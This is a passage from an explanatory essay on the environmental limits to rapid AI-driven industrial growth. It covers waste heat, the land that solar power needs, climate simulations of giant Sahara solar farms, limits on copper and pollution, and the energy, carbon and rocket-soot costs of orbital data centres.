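Murphy's reasons for dismissing waste heat apply to an economy of human workers that runs mostly on fossil fuels. They are weaker for an industrial explosion, in which machines would do the work and fusion or solar plants could supply the power. Whether such growth will happen is much less certain than how it would affect the temperature.

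### Could AI boil the oceans in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same physics to AI. They call the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100°C the Kelvin Limit, and calculate the time to reach it as:

*years = k ÷ growth rate*

Here *k* is the natural logarithm of the heat needed divided by present energy use. They find that *k* is about 10, so energy use growing at 15 per cent a year would reach the limit in 67 years.

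The 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy people use, including for cars, heating and steelmaking, which is 633 exajoules a year. By their method, boiling would take about 22,000 times that amount, and *k*, the natural logarithm of 22,000, is 10. If they had started from data centres' 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, *k* would have been about 16 and the time about 107 years. Data centres would have to keep growing at 15 per cent a year until they used about nine million times as much electricity as they do now. The IEA's forecast of 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, but only for five years.

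*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, treats the starting figure of 633 exajoules as data centres' demand alone, but the figure is too large for that. The post is right that people could not survive until the surface reached 100°C, so they would have less than 67 years if all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. Energy use would reach 10,000 terawatts in about 41 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation also ignores the greenhouse effect by starting from 255 kelvin instead of the actual 288. Correcting this roughly halves the heat needed but shortens the time only from 67 years to 62, because the last doubling takes only a few years at the assumed exponential growth rate.

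In a separate computer simulation, they treat growth more carefully, with AI's energy demand rising by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. Solar panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion uses up the oceans' deuterium by 2200. But the simulation leaves out the climate, so its economy keeps growing on Earth for decades after its waste heat would have boiled the water. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that the obvious next step is to collect solar energy in space. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from that.

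### A tenth boundary and a 6.5-year countdown

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI and its heat as a tenth planetary boundary. They warn that heat will breach "critical planetary ecological thresholds" in less than 6.5 years unless society changes radically.

One calculation is based on a critical threshold of 1.5°C of global warming, with 0.3°C remaining. Warming the planet's surface by 1°C, counting the upper ocean, takes an estimated 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3°C takes about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth's energy imbalance, estimated at 1.36 watts per square metre, adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, warming would reach the threshold in 6.5 years.

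The countdown is based on Earth's whole energy imbalance, which is driven by greenhouse gases. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is about one part in 12,500 of the yearly imbalance. If every data centre stopped releasing heat, the countdown would lengthen by about four and a half hours.

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is minor now and that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance. They still warn that unchecked growth in computing could shorten the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over those years, which is ten to twenty times all human energy use, while data centres now use 0.055 terawatts.

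The date is plausible, but it has little to do with AI. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate it would pass 1.5°C around 2030, sooner than Zhu and Zhu's countdown ends. Zhu and Zhu describe the end of the countdown as an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem, but 1.5°C is a limit that governments chose. Although the risk of passing tipping points rises with every fraction of a degree, no one has shown that the world's ecosystems would collapse together at 1.5°C.

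The proposed boundary would track the new waste heat from AI minus the heat that AI saves elsewhere. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first part of a longer work, gives the example of planning better routes for more than 40,000 large cargo ships. This might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel, which holds roughly ten thousand times as much energy. The paper also acknowledges the rebound effect, predicting that markets will use such savings for more production.

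Waste heat is too small a part of the problem for this balance to make much difference today. Even if AI eliminated all 20 terawatts of human waste heat, that would offset only about 3 per cent of the figure Zhu and Zhu use for Earth's energy imbalance. They acknowledge that their most hopeful scenario, in which Earth starts to lose heat, depends on AI also helping to reduce the greenhouse effect.

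The existing framework could also cover waste heat without a tenth boundary. Radiative forcing is already a control variable for climate change, and scientists could add waste heat to it watt for watt. Treating AI's heat separately would make little sense physically, since a joule of heat warms the planet equally whether it comes from a server or a steelworks.

### Would growth stop in time?

Energy use may level off long before waste heat matters. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth, including rising electricity prices and a shortage of training text. Murphy thinks total energy use is more likely to peak within decades than to keep growing for centuries.

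The economy might keep growing for a while after energy use stopped growing, as people spent more on things such as art and counselling. Murphy doubts this could last. If physical goods started at half the economy and stayed constant while the whole economy grew by 2.3 per cent a year, their share would fall to 5 per cent after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and energy would cost almost nothing, even though supplies were limited and everyone needed them. One rich person could then buy them all and raise the price. If he is right, limits on energy would eventually limit the whole economy, which would give people a strong motive to keep raising energy use.

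A government that waited for the warming to become obvious might act too late, because the ocean warms slowly and most of the growth in an industrial explosion would come in the last few years. If energy use doubled every year until it reached 10,000 terawatts, the waste heat released by then would total about 4.6 × 10²³ joules. On Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the planet's heat capacity, that would warm the surface by only about 1°C, though the actual warming could be a few degrees because such rapid heating would not have time to reach far into the ocean. Most of the eventual 15°C of warming would still be to come. People could avoid it by shutting down machines, but by then they might depend on those machines for almost everything.

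### How far efficiency could go

More efficient machines could do the same work with less heat. Computing has a great deal of room for this. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information:

*minimum energy = k × T × ln 2*

In this formula, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Zhu and Zhu report that today's logic circuits typically use about 100,000 times as much. Reducing that to the minimum would allow computing to double about 17 times with no increase in heat, but it is hard to get near the minimum because useful computers have to run fast. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the minimum, but nobody has built a practical machine that does.

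Zhu and Zhu reject quantum computers as a way around the waste-heat limit because some need to run at about 0.015 kelvin. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 20,000 joules of work. But the processor gives off very little heat, and a quantum computer needs far fewer steps for some problems, so it could use less energy per answer than a conventional computer.

Other machines have less room than computers to become more efficient. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and that the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Mines, smelters and factories would probably use most of the energy in an industrial explosion, so any gains in computing efficiency would help only partly.

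Improvements in efficiency also delay warming by less when the economy grows faster. A tenfold cut in heat per unit of output would delay reaching any given temperature by 230 years if output grew by 1 per cent a year, but by just over three years if output doubled annually.

### Reflecting sunlight to offset the heat

People could also offset waste heat by reflecting sunlight before Earth absorbs it. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space but don't estimate the cost of either. Offsetting 10,000 terawatts of waste heat would require cutting the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 8 per cent.

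Cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere would be cheap at first. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith of Yale University estimated in 2020 that aircraft could provide similar cooling for about $18 billion a year per degree. At that price, offsetting 15°C would cost $270 billion a year, a trivial sum for an economy hundreds of times larger than today's. The true cost would be higher, because particles clump together as their number grows and each tonne reflects less light. Nobody knows whether particles could provide anything like 15°C of cooling.

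In 2006, the astronomer Roger Angel proposed blocking 1.8 per cent of sunlight with trillions of small spacecraft between Earth and the Sun. He estimated that they would weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and cost a few trillion dollars. This shade would offset about 2,200 terawatts of waste heat. Offsetting 10,000 terawatts would require a shade more than four times as large, which an industry able to use that much energy might easily be able to build.

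The larger drawbacks would be environmental. Plants and solar panels would receive less light. Rainfall would also change, because the pattern of cooling from reflected sunlight differs from the pattern of heating from factories. The reflective particles would need constant replacement, and if the supply failed while industry kept running, much of the warming they had masked would occur within years.

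A shade in space could cool Earth too much if war or economic collapse shut down the industry but left the shade in place. Earth would lose the waste heat and still receive 8 per cent less sunlight, so it could cool by about as much as the waste heat would have warmed it. The people who relied on the shade would therefore also need a dependable way to turn it aside.

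## Land, minerals and pollution in a much larger economy

A growing economy could avoid much of the waste heat from fuels by running on solar power, which mostly redirects energy that Earth would absorb anyway. But sunlight delivers little power per square metre, so the panels would take up a lot of land. Manufacturing the panels and the machines they power would also require metals and release chemicals that can stay in the environment for centuries.

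### How much land solar power needs

The area of panels an economy needs depends on how much electricity each square metre yields, averaged over day and night and all seasons:

*panel area = power needed ÷ (average sunlight × efficiency)*

Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, a 20 per cent efficient panel yields 40 watts per square metre. At that yield, 200 terawatts, or ten times today's energy use, would need 5 million square kilometres of panels, a little over half the area of the Sahara. The 10,000 terawatts that Forethought treats as a limit would need 250 million square kilometres, but Earth has only 149 million square kilometres of land, including Antarctica. Covering the whole planet, oceans included, would yield about 20,000 terawatts, only twice that limit.

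Forty watts per square metre is a fair figure for a modern panel in a sunny place, but too high for a solar farm. Stern, Muller and colleagues (2023) report in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* that sunshine averages 103 watts per square metre over the year at a German site, 171 in Panama and 242 in the Israeli desert. Panels that are 20 per cent efficient would yield 21, 34 and 48 watts per square metre at these sites. The solar farm at the Israeli site produces only 14 watts per square metre of ground, because its panels are less efficient and cover only 43 per cent of the land. Operators leave gaps between the rows so that they don't shade one another and vehicles can get through.

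*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) uses a solar yield of 5.4 watts per square metre of ground. At that rate, all the land on Earth would supply 804 terawatts. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gets 6,000 terawatts from the same land, or about 40 watts per square metre, which would require gapless panels across every forest, mountain range and ice sheet.

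The table shows how much the answer varies. The rows for panels assume 200 watts of sunlight and no gaps.

| Source of the yield | Watts per square metre | Area for 200 terawatts, million km² | Area for 10,000 terawatts, million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms, Kopparapu and colleagues' figure | 5.4 | 37 | 1,850 |
| Israeli desert solar farm | 14 | 14 | 710 |
| Panels, 10 per cent efficient | 20 | 10 | 500 |
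| Panels, 20 per cent efficient | 40 | 5 | 250 |
| Panels, 30 per cent efficient | 60 | 3.3 | 170 |
| Panels, 40 per cent efficient | 80 | 2.5 | 125 |

The best laboratory solar cells that stack two light-absorbing materials reach about 35 per cent efficiency. Even at 40 per cent, solar panels producing 10,000 terawatts would take up more than four-fifths of all land.

Farmers grow crops on about 16 million square kilometres and graze animals on roughly twice that area. At the desert farm's yield, generating 200 terawatts would take nearly as much land as the world's crops, though sheep and some crops do well among solar panels. Kopparapu and colleagues cite research suggesting that human well-being stops improving at about 75 gigajoules per person per year. At that level, 10 billion people would need only 24 terawatts, which solar farms could supply from 3 per cent of the land. Land would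 become a severe constraint only if most of the energy went to something other than ordinary human needs.

The speed of growth also matters. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, solar farms supplying all the world's energy would cover 23 per cent of the land by 2137, an area about the size of Africa. If energy use doubled every year, the share of land covered would rise from 2.4 to 23 per cent in a little over three years.

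Floating panels would spare farmland. At 40 watts per square metre, panels supplying 200 terawatts would cover 1.4 per cent of the ocean, while 10,000 terawatts would require about 70 per cent. Most floating solar farms today are on lakes and reservoirs, and builders on the open sea would have to deal with storms, salt and long cables. Shading a small area of water might matter little, but covering most of the ocean would deprive plankton of light, and nearly all marine animals ultimately depend on plankton for food.

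### Why the reflectivity of the ground matters

How much heat dark panels add depends on the ground they cover. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) gives the extra heat per square metre:

*extra heat = (share of light the ground reflected − share the solar farm reflects) × sunlight*

Applying this to the sites that Stern and colleagues compared shows how much the location matters.

| Site | Ground reflects | Solar farm reflects | Extra heat, watts per square metre | Electricity, watts per square metre | Extra heat per unit of electricity |
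|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20% | 13% | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Panama | 18% | 10% | 14 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Israeli desert | 38% | 17% | 51 | 14 | 3.6 |

Solar farms on dark ground avoid more than two-thirds of the roughly three units of heat that a nuclear power station releases, but the desert farm avoids none of it. The true heat figures for solar are somewhat lower, because air and clouds would have absorbed part of the reflected light anyway. Panels twice as efficient would halve the desert figure. Floating panels would add very little heat, because seawater is almost as dark as a panel. Choosing a site therefore involves a trade-off, since deserts are the easiest land to spare but are where panels add the most heat.

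Someone measuring only the ground temperature could easily miss the effect. Stern and colleagues found that at midday in summer, the surface temperature was almost the same in the solar farm as in the open desert, about 50°C. But the farm released 358 watts of heat per square metre into the air, compared with 199 from the desert.

For a country replacing coal or gas, this extra heat is a minor drawback. Stern and colleagues estimate that the carbon savings outweigh the darkening after about two and a half years. They assume that each unit of solar electricity replaces a unit generated from fossil fuels. If the panels powered additional robots and factories instead, they would darken the ground without cutting emissions.

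### Climate simulations of giant desert solar farms

Very large solar farms could also change the weather, sometimes on other continents. *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (Li, Kalnay and colleagues, 2018) simulated wind and solar farms covering the desert. In the simulation, the Sahara warmed and rainfall more than doubled, with the largest increases in the Sahel, the dry belt to its south.

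The rain increased because dark panels heated the air. The warm air rose, which lowered the pressure and drew in moist air from the ocean, and this air also rose and produced rain. Plants then spread, which increased the rain further because plants are darker than sand and release moisture. Wind turbines contributed by slowing the air near the ground. Li and colleagues found only small effects in other deserts.

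Li and colleagues concentrated on the region. In *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), Zhengyao Lu of Lund University and colleagues used a model that also simulates the ocean and sea ice, so they could follow the effects around the world. They ran simulations with panels covering 20 per cent and 50 per cent of the Sahara. The figures below come from a later presentation of this work, *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

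| Result | 20 per cent covered | 50 per cent covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average power, terawatts | 91 | 218 |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara, millimetres a day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Global warming | 0.16°C | 0.39°C |
| Change in Arctic sea ice | −0.7% | −5.3% |

In the simulations, the tropical rain belt shifted north and the Amazon dried out. Lu and Smith report in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* that the region lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained. The Amazon forest deteriorated, while trees in the far north spread towards the Arctic. Tropical cyclones became more frequent along the coasts of North America and East Asia. Extra cloud also cut solar panel output in places including India, southern Europe and the western United States.

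The panels in the larger simulation supply slightly more than the 200 terawatts of the earlier example, so the simulation gives a rough idea of the effects a tenfold increase in energy use might have if most of the panels were in one desert. But it assumes that the panels generate nearly 50 watts per square metre of ground. At the Israeli farm's yield, covering half the Sahara would supply only about 65 terawatts, and supplying 200 terawatts would take more than the whole desert.

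The simulated warming may also be too low. Lu and Smith describe the heat from light that the panels fail to convert, but not the heat from using the electricity. If the model leaves that out, using all 218 terawatts would add about another 0.3°C. The simulation also held atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level, so it excludes any warming from carbon released by the dying parts of the Amazon. It also left out Saharan dust, which carries nutrients to the Amazon. Lu and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their results resemble evidence from about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was green.

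Simulated solar panels had the opposite effect on rain in another desert. In *Large-scale photovoltaic deployment in the Taklamakan Desert could intensify regional water stress*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated panels across the Tarim Basin in north-west China. Rainfall and river runoff fell by more than 30 per cent because highly efficient panels made the surface more reflective and cooler. In *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim*, Samanta and Rehfeld (2026) also found that very efficient panels cooled the land in global simulations, while inefficient ones warmed it.

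A nearly black solar panel can't reflect more light than sand, so the cooling probably comes from a common modelling shortcut that counts electricity as reflected light because it leaves the site. This makes sense for local weather but not for global temperature, because the electricity still turns into heat when people use it. Reflectivity drives the outcome in all the simulations, which also show that changing a desert can affect other places. Their results differ too much to predict rainfall at a particular place.

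### Copper, from ore to scrap

Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. Reserves, the ore that companies could mine profitably now, contain 980 million tonnes, according to US Geological Survey figures that Binder uses. Resources, which include known deposits that are too costly to mine now, contain 1,500 million tonnes. At today's rate of mining, the reserves would last about 43 years. If demand were ten times as high, the reserves would last just over four years and the resources would last six and a half.

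The Survey has estimated that undiscovered deposits contain another 3,500 million tonnes. Together with the known resources, that would meet tenfold demand for about 22 years. But if demand doubled every year from today's level, miners would use up the reserves in the sixth year, and the other known resources and the undiscovered deposits in the eighth.

Copper mining would do more environmental damage well before copper ran out. Companies generally mine the richest accessible ore first, and as the ore's grade (the share of metal in it) falls, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Miners now process about 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, or 4.6 billion tonnes of rock a year. Producing ten times as much copper from ore half as rich would require 92 billion tonnes of rock a year, close to the weight of everything people now extract from the Earth annually, including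 sand, fuels and crops.

Crushing the rock would take about twenty times as much energy as it does now. Nearly all the rock would become waste, much of it a fine sludge that mines store behind dams. This sludge can leak acid and metals into rivers. In 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people.

Manufacturers can replace copper with aluminium in most cables. Aluminium is far more abundant, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity, so avoiding a shortage of copper ore this way would increase demand for power. Better smelters could save only a limited amount of energy, because Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium producers already use no more than about twice the minimum that physics allows. Ten times the metal would therefore need at least five times the energy, unless it came from scrap.

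Recycling avoids most of the mining and much of the energy, but it works poorly when demand is growing fast. Today's scrap comes from products that people bought years ago, when they used less metal. Even if recyclers recovered everything, scrap could supply only this share of current demand:

*share from scrap = 2^(−product lifetime ÷ doubling time)*

If copper products last 25 years and demand doubles every 25 years, scrap can meet half of demand. If products last ten years and demand doubles every year, scrap can meet only a thousandth of it. Recycling could sustain an enormous economy once growth stopped, but the growth itself would require newly mined material.

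Better design might save more copper. Binder describes a minimal solar power system, with batteries and long power lines, that would need about 0.9 kilograms of copper per kilowatt of average output. According to a 2021 IEA study, solar farms used nearly 3 kilograms per kilowatt of peak capacity, which is around 15 kilograms per kilowatt of average output. Building 200 terawatts of average output with today's designs would take about 3 billion tonnes of copper, twice the world's known resources, while Binder's design would need less than 180 million tonnes.

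The figures in Binder's table imply that the power system would exhaust copper resources at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would become scarce only once they covered most of it. Nickel reserves would run out at about 540 terawatts and tin reserves at about 480. His panels also need caesium and iodine, whose reserves would run out at 60 to 70 terawatts, though he notes that seawater contains plenty of iodine and that other designs could probably avoid caesium. These figures exclude the metal in robots, factories and buildings. Minerals probably wouldn't prevent a tenfold expansion with designs like these, but a hundredfold one would need substitutes that nobody has yet developed at scale.

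### Pollution that people notice late

The planetary boundary for novel entities limits the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing to zero. Scientists based the boundary on testing because no single concentration limit could cover hundreds of thousands of registered chemicals and mixtures, each with its own effects. But if factories made ten times as much of the same untested chemicals, the share would stay the same while the amount in rivers and soil rose. Using this share as the control variable could therefore miss most of the increase in harm in a much larger economy.

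Chip factories use some of the most persistent substances known. Manufacturers use PFAS, a family of chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds, in the light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits and in seals and pipes that resist corrosion. Many PFAS don't break down in nature. Factories also clean their equipment with nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that stays in the air for more than 500 years and, tonne for tonne, warms the planet about 17,000 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. Kopparapu and colleagues list nitrogen trifluoride among the signs astronomers might use to detect industry on another planet, because natural processes produce so little of such gases.

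People often discover the harm from such substances decades after releasing them. The American company 3M began making PFOS, a type of PFAS, around 1950. It announced in 2000 that it would stop, after tests found the chemical in the blood of people across the United States. Governments restricted PFOS internationally in 2009 but exempted some uses in chip making because manufacturers had no ready replacement.

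A delay like this does far more damage when production is growing quickly. If people need ten years to notice a harm and ban the chemical responsible, production growing at 3 per cent a year rises by about a third in that time. Production that doubles every four years grows almost sixfold. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy's output could double every year. If the chemical's production did the same, it would grow about a thousandfold, and nearly all of the chemical ever made would have entered use during the delay. A ban would end production but would not remove a persistent chemical already in the water.

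AI could shorten the delay by predicting which chemicals are toxic before anyone makes them and by monitoring pollution more closely. It couldn't shorten every delay, because some cancers take decades to develop and some pollutants take years to seep into groundwater. A government could require testing before factories expanded production, but this would slow growth in the industries that depend on new materials.

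Binder's solar design would speed up construction by using panels that last one year instead of twenty-five, but it could also increase pollution. By his figures, 200 terawatts of these panels would contain about 12 million tonnes of lead, roughly as much as the world uses in a year. If growth stopped and the design stayed the same, recyclers would have to recover that much lead every year from thin outdoor panels. Losing 1 per cent would release 120,000 tonnes a year. Manufacturers could switch to durable panels once growth slowed, but if short-lived ones remained cheaper, somebody would have to make them switch.

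Few robotics researchers write about such effects. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model to classify nearly 50,000 papers and found that only 7 per cent mentioned any wider social or ecological impact. This suggests that designers rarely treat the environment as part of the problem they are solving, though it doesn't show that their robots will pollute.

### Resource scarcity and past growth

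*The industrial explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that resource shortages probably won't stop rapid growth because they have never capped GDP growth before. People used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mines. Copper fits this account. In the mid-1990s, the US Geological Survey put copper reserves at about 310 million tonnes. The world has mined more than that since, yet reserves have tripled because companies found new deposits and learned to profit from poorer ore.

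A commenter replied that people spent most of history at the Malthusian limit, where population grows until food runs short. Land shortages did hold back economies for thousands of years, so the claim applies mainly to the last two centuries. During those centuries, demand for metals usually took decades to double, which gave companies time to explore and build mines. Robots might do both much faster, but past growth is no evidence that they could keep up with demand that doubled every year.

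The record is also weak evidence about environmental damage, because GDP can keep growing while mines produce more waste, and low metal prices may partly reflect mining companies not paying for all the harm they cause. Economic growth would cause less damage if it needed fewer materials, but the evidence for such a shift is weak. Between 1970 and 2024, yearly extraction of materials rose from about 30 billion to 106 billion tonnes, according to the United Nations Environment Programme, while the world economy grew about fivefold. Material use therefore grew more slowly than output, which is called relative decoupling, but most of this decoupling happened before 2000. Since then, material use has grown about as fast as output.

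Some rich countries appear to have done better, partly because they import goods whose raw materials other countries extract. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that material use often grew more slowly than GDP but rarely fell while GDP grew. A tenfold larger economy would use about six times as much material if the pattern since 1970 continued, and about ten times as much if the pattern since 2000 continued.

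An industrial explosion would probably do worse than either pattern, because past decoupling came partly from a shift towards services, whereas this growth would consist of mines, factories and machines. Designers could still make each machine from less material. Binder's solar power system uses about a seventeenth as much copper per unit of power as today's solar farms. If engineers achieved a saving that large throughout the economy, copper use would return to its present level after about four doublings of output, and the next doubling would double it.

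## Moving computing and industry off Earth

Heat, land and pollution limit an economy that stays on Earth, but some industry could move into orbit. Solar panels there take up no farmland, and machines can radiate most of their waste heat into space. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, told American regulators that data centres on satellites could reduce the environmental impact of those on the ground.

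Computing is the easiest industry to move off Earth because its product is data, which weighs nothing. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) argues that sending data down from orbit is far safer and more efficient than beaming electricity to the ground. Beamed electricity would also end up as heat on Earth, so it would not help with the limit on waste heat.

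### Orbital data centres in late 2026

So far, companies have tested individual chips in orbit, not whole data centres. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that the startup Starcloud ran an advanced AI chip on a satellite in late 2025 and Google did the same in October 2026. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for a computing network called Starmind. SpaceX has to launch the first by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by 2040. Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027. Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites of its own, according to Fast Company Middle East.

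The licence is weak evidence of what SpaceX will build. Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* reports that the company once sought permission for 42,000 Starlink internet satellites and now has just over 11,000. Before listing its shares, SpaceX told investors that orbital data centres relied on unproven technology and might not be commercially viable.

Cost is one reason to doubt that computing will move into orbit. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to compete with data centres on the ground. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Google's study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), estimates that power in space could cost about as much as power on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram.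 Its figures imply that rockets would have to carry about 370,000 tonnes into orbit before prices fell that far.

Some computing would also work badly in orbit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 racks of chips in one building with 8,000 satellites linked by lasers. Each satellite can exchange data directly with only four to six neighbours, while cables on the ground give the racks at least ten times as many parallel paths. Training a large model requires constant exchange between chips, so van Berkel thinks training in orbit is unlikely to be competitive, though running finished models there may be feasible. Most of AI's energy goes to running models, so most of the demand could still move to orbit.

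### Power from the Sun and cooling by radiation

A satellite can stay in sunlight almost all the time if its orbit follows the line between day and night. Van Berkel estimates that panels in such an orbit would yield about 400 watts per square metre, ten times as much as good panels in a sunny place on Earth. Turyshev estimates that a gigawatt of computing would need 5.6 square kilometres of panels, allowing for ageing, gaps and the satellites' other equipment. The Israeli desert solar farm would need about 70 square kilometres of land to supply the same power.

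Like Earth, the satellites can lose the resulting heat only by radiating it. The area they need follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

*radiator area = heat ÷ (0.765 × σ × T⁴)*

The factor of 0.765 is Turyshev's allowance for a surface that emits 90 per cent as much as a perfect radiator and has 15 per cent of its view blocked. At 350 kelvin, or 77°C, each square metre emits 651 watts, so radiating one gigawatt takes about 1.5 square kilometres. Flat panels radiate from both faces, so the panels could have half that area. The radiating area would be 2.8 square kilometres at 300 kelvin and 0.9 at 400 kelvin, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiator and fail if they get too hot, which limits how hot the radiator can be. In Turyshev's full example, radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth, which raises the area to 2.5 square kilometres.

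Each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and up to 250 kilowatts of solar power, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At 350 kelvin, that radiator could shed only about 143 kilowatts of heat, so the satellites must run hotter or average well below their peak power. A million of them would provide roughly 140 to 250 gigawatts, while the world's data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025.

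Some of the heat would still reach Earth. The planet fills a quarter to a third of the sky around a satellite at Starmind's altitudes, so it would receive about that share of the heat if the radiators emitted evenly in all directions. Engineers could reduce the share by aiming the radiators away from Earth or using higher orbits.

### Energy and carbon dioxide per gigawatt

Most of the environmental impact depends on how much the satellites weigh. Musk expects 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites, which carry internet traffic, produce about 50 kilowatts per tonne by van Berkel's figures, and Turyshev's reference design delivers about 20. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by spreading the chips across the solar panels, so that each panel also serves as a radiator.

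The table assumes that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, carries 200 tonnes per launch and that satellites last five years. The figure of 5,490 tonnes of carbon dioxide per launch comes from Impakter's *Data centres in space*. The launch energy is the energy content of the methane that would produce this much carbon dioxide when burned.

| For one gigawatt | Musk's target | Starlink V3 | Turyshev's design |
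|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, tonnes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 49,000 |
| Launches | 50 | 100 | 245 |
| Launch energy, share of five-year output | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Launch carbon dioxide, grams per kilowatt-hour | 6 | 13 | 31 |
| Mass burning up on re-entry, tonnes a year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 9,800 |

Manufacturing might take more energy than launching. A generous allowance for manufacturing is 1,000 megajoules per kilogram, about five times what it takes to make aluminium from ore. Manufacture and launch together would then use 10 per cent of the lightest design's lifetime output and 47 per cent of the heaviest's. Both designs would produce more energy than they used, but the heaviest would be a poor use of energy, because solar panels on the ground typically generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a year and then last another two decades or more.

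The launch emissions are far below the 396 grams per kilowatt-hour from the electricity that data centres use now. They are similar to the lifetime emissions of wind and solar farms, so moving to orbit would cut carbon by about as much as building clean power on the ground. Carbon Trust's *Data centres in space* similarly finds that a five-gigawatt data centre on the American grid emits 13.5 million tonnes a year, more than all the launches needed to put it in orbit. On a grid as clean as those in the Nordic countries, however, the move would not save enough carbon within the chips' useful life to offset the launches.

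In *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025) found that computing in orbit causes significantly higher emissions than computing on the ground, even under optimistic assumptions, mainly because of launch and re-entry. The table is more optimistic, probably because of a difference in how much computing each kilogram of satellite provides. It also leaves out manufacturing emissions and everything in the exhaust except carbon dioxide.

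### Rocket soot in the upper atmosphere

Soot from a car or factory usually falls or washes out of the air within days or weeks. Rockets release soot above rain clouds, where it stays for 2.5 to 3 years. Eloise Marais of University College London says in *SpaceX Starlink and other satellite megaconstellations are creating an 'unregulated geoengineering experiment'* that this gives rocket soot about 540 times the climate effect of soot released at the surface.

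The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the stratosphere but leaves less sunlight for the air and ground below. Barker (2025), also at University College London, modelled the soot from rocket launches in 2029. Before the stratosphere adjusted, the soot added 0.0065 watts per square metre to the planet's energy balance. Once the stratosphere had warmed and begun radiating more heat, the soot had a cooling effect of 0.0064 watts per square metre. This is about 0.2 per cent of the size of humanity's total radiative forcing, which warms the planet.

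A million data-centre satellites could make the effect much larger. Researchers at the same university estimated that the satellites would raise emissions from launches and re-entries to 70–150 times current levels, according to Daily Sabah. If the cooling grew from Barker's 2029 figure in proportion to emissions, it would reach 0.4 to 1 watt per square metre, similar in size to the climate boundary's limit. This estimate is probably too high, because most satellite launches now burn kerosene, while Starship burns methane, which should make less soot. But even a smaller cooling could alter rainfall, as reflective particles could, and most of the cooling would end within a few years if the launches stopped.

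### Burning satellites and the ozone layer

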